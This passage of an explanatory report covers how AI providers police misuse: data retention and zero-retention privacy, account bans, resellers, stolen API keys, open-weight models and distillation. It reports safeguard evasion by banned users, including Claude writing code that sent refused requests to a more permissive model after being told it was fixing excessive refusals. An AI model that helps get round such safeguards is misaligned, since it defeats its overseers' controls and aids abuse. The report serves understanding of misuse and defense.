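A provider can also ban the wrong customer when an attacker steals a company's API key, because the attack looks like the company's own activity. Closing the account stops the attacker but also cuts off the victim. Canceling the key and calling the customer would usually be better.

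### The conflict with privacy

Investigators can connect requests only if someone has kept them. But banks, hospitals and law firms give agents confidential material, and some have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps none of it. Automated safeguards can still check each request as it arrives, but they can't connect it with earlier ones.

OpenAI normally keeps records of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but lets approved customers choose zero data retention. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days, even for business customers who had zero data retention on older models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends this rule to the current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

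Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this with the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

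Keeping data for thirty days would cover the three weeks in which the attacker used a stolen key, but not the nine months that a Chinese group spent attacking targets in Vietnam. In a case that long, investigators would have only the most recent month of data unless a safeguard had flagged something earlier, because flagged data can be kept longer.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's rule with OpenAI's new Private Safety Processing system. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated software looks for patterns across a customer's requests. The customer can store the data itself, or have OpenAI store it encrypted with keys only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns the problem's category and severity, but its staff can't read the conversation.

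Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts and have their staff review any flags. Anthropic planned to phase the system in from the fall. Until it is ready, some customers can use the Fable models internally with zero data retention, so Anthropic has temporarily given up some of the monitoring it considers necessary.

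These systems should work well when a bank's key has been stolen or one of its employees is misusing an agent, because the bank wants to stop the misuse and its staff can check whether the work was legitimate. They are less useful if the customer is the attacker, since a fraudulent company could ignore warnings about its own fraud. OpenAI would at least get a signal it could act on, whereas Anthropic's announcement describes flags going directly to the customer.

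If OpenAI relied on that signal alone, it might also ban an honest customer without seeing the work that triggered the ban. The customer can appeal by sharing the relevant records, but a law firm may not be allowed to share them.

OpenAI has a rule similar to Anthropic's retention rule for verified security teams. Approved organizations can use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention only if they set up Private Safety Processing. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models to investigate a severe risk, and may then have people review flagged content. But it must notify the customer in writing first, which gives a customer who is misusing the models time to leave.

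The virus research platform shows that this concern is realistic. It had used a zero-retention service to hide the content of its requests, and its users kept reaching Claude through such services after the ban.

### Where banned users go

The platform's operator regained access to Claude within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions registered under new identities. The ban caused some disruption, but the research continued.

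The rules against multiple accounts and resold access are hard to enforce against people who make a business of creating accounts. Anthropic found one reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, which replaced each account as Anthropic banned it. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organization behind a group of accounts so that it can ban them together. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, which it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

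A banned user who turns to a reseller might also be cheated. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called discounted access to Claude, but secretly sent the requests to another model and stole its customers' login details.

Stolen API keys are more useful to an attacker than a new account, because someone else pays for the work and appears to be responsible for it. Banning the attacker's own account does little to stop them if they have other people's keys. Customers can make their keys harder to steal by keeping them out of public code.

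Banned users can also switch to another company. The virus research platform's developer changed the software so that requests Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developer described the task as fixing excessive refusals.

Banned users also keep what they have already made. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons, but found evidence that the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

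### What changes when a model is downloaded

A banned user can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers, where most of the restrictions in this table no longer apply.

| Restriction | Model used through its provider | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | The provider can close the account | The license may forbid misuse, but the developer can't see it |
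| Trained refusals | The user can't change the model's training | The user can train the model further to refuse less |
| Classifiers | The provider decides when they run | They run only if the user installs them |
| Identity checks | The provider can require them for risky work | Nobody checks who is using the model |
| Records of use | The provider may keep them or monitor them | The user can delete them |
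| Fixes for jailbreaks | The provider can apply them for everyone | Existing copies don't change |

Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can set rules and ban customers like any other provider. But a banned customer can still use the same model elsewhere.

Open-weight models trail the best models at hacking, but how far depends on the task. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 at finding the flaws in Amazon's report, but that was a fairly short task. The result doesn't show whether an open-weight model could run a long intrusion, where it would have to react to an unfamiliar network and recover from its own mistakes.

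Indirect evidence suggests that some gap remained. While preparing GLM-5.3, Zhipu, a Chinese company that has released many of its GLM models for download, gave hacking exercises to another American company's best model and collected the answers. It would have had little reason to do this if its own models were already as good.

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and it can narrow the gap. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in a campaign that it attributed to Alibaba. It also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied answers contain little about hacking. The new model gets these abilities without the original's safeguards. Anthropic competes with companies that distill its models and has an interest in stopping them, but other researchers could test its claim about distillation.

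It is hard to know how often attackers use open-weight models, because no provider sees what happens on a private computer. Two of Anthropic's cases show that users can get Claude's help to build systems that don't depend on it, though neither case involved fraud or a break-in. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that ran on local models, so banning him stopped his work with Claude but not the platform. A Chinese defense researcher connected targeting software built with Claude to a model on an internal network.

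### Do provider limits mainly burden defenders?

Critics of strict limits argue that attackers will go elsewhere while honest defenders wait for approval. The virus research platform supports this argument, since its operator got around both the ban and the refusals. The intrusions in Anthropic's September report also support it. The attackers broke into dozens of organizations without Fable or Mythos, so restricting those models wouldn't have stopped them.

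Supporters of limits respond that users who go elsewhere often have to settle for a worse model. The extortionist who turned to AI companies tried more than a dozen approaches but never reached the unreleased Claude model. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up and switched to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. Classifiers blocked a researcher's work on dangerous bird flu viruses on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used only two of its weakest. Anthropic estimated that the researcher got mainly clerical help.

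The effort banned users put into returning also suggests that they value what they lost. If open-weight models served them equally well, they would have little reason to steal keys or buy access from resellers. But Anthropic sees only the people who come back, so its reports wouldn't include those who switched to an open-weight model and were satisfied with it.

If limits do keep attackers from the best models, they mainly delay attacks, because other models improve. Defenders benefit only if they use the delay to repair their systems, which is much easier with the strongest models. Slow approval for honest security teams therefore wastes part of that delay.

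A provider's records of an attack are useful even when its model gave the attacker no special advantage. Anthropic used its records of the ShinyHunters break-ins to contact victims and authorities. If the attackers had used a downloaded model, the victims would have had to discover the thefts themselves or wait for the ransom demand.
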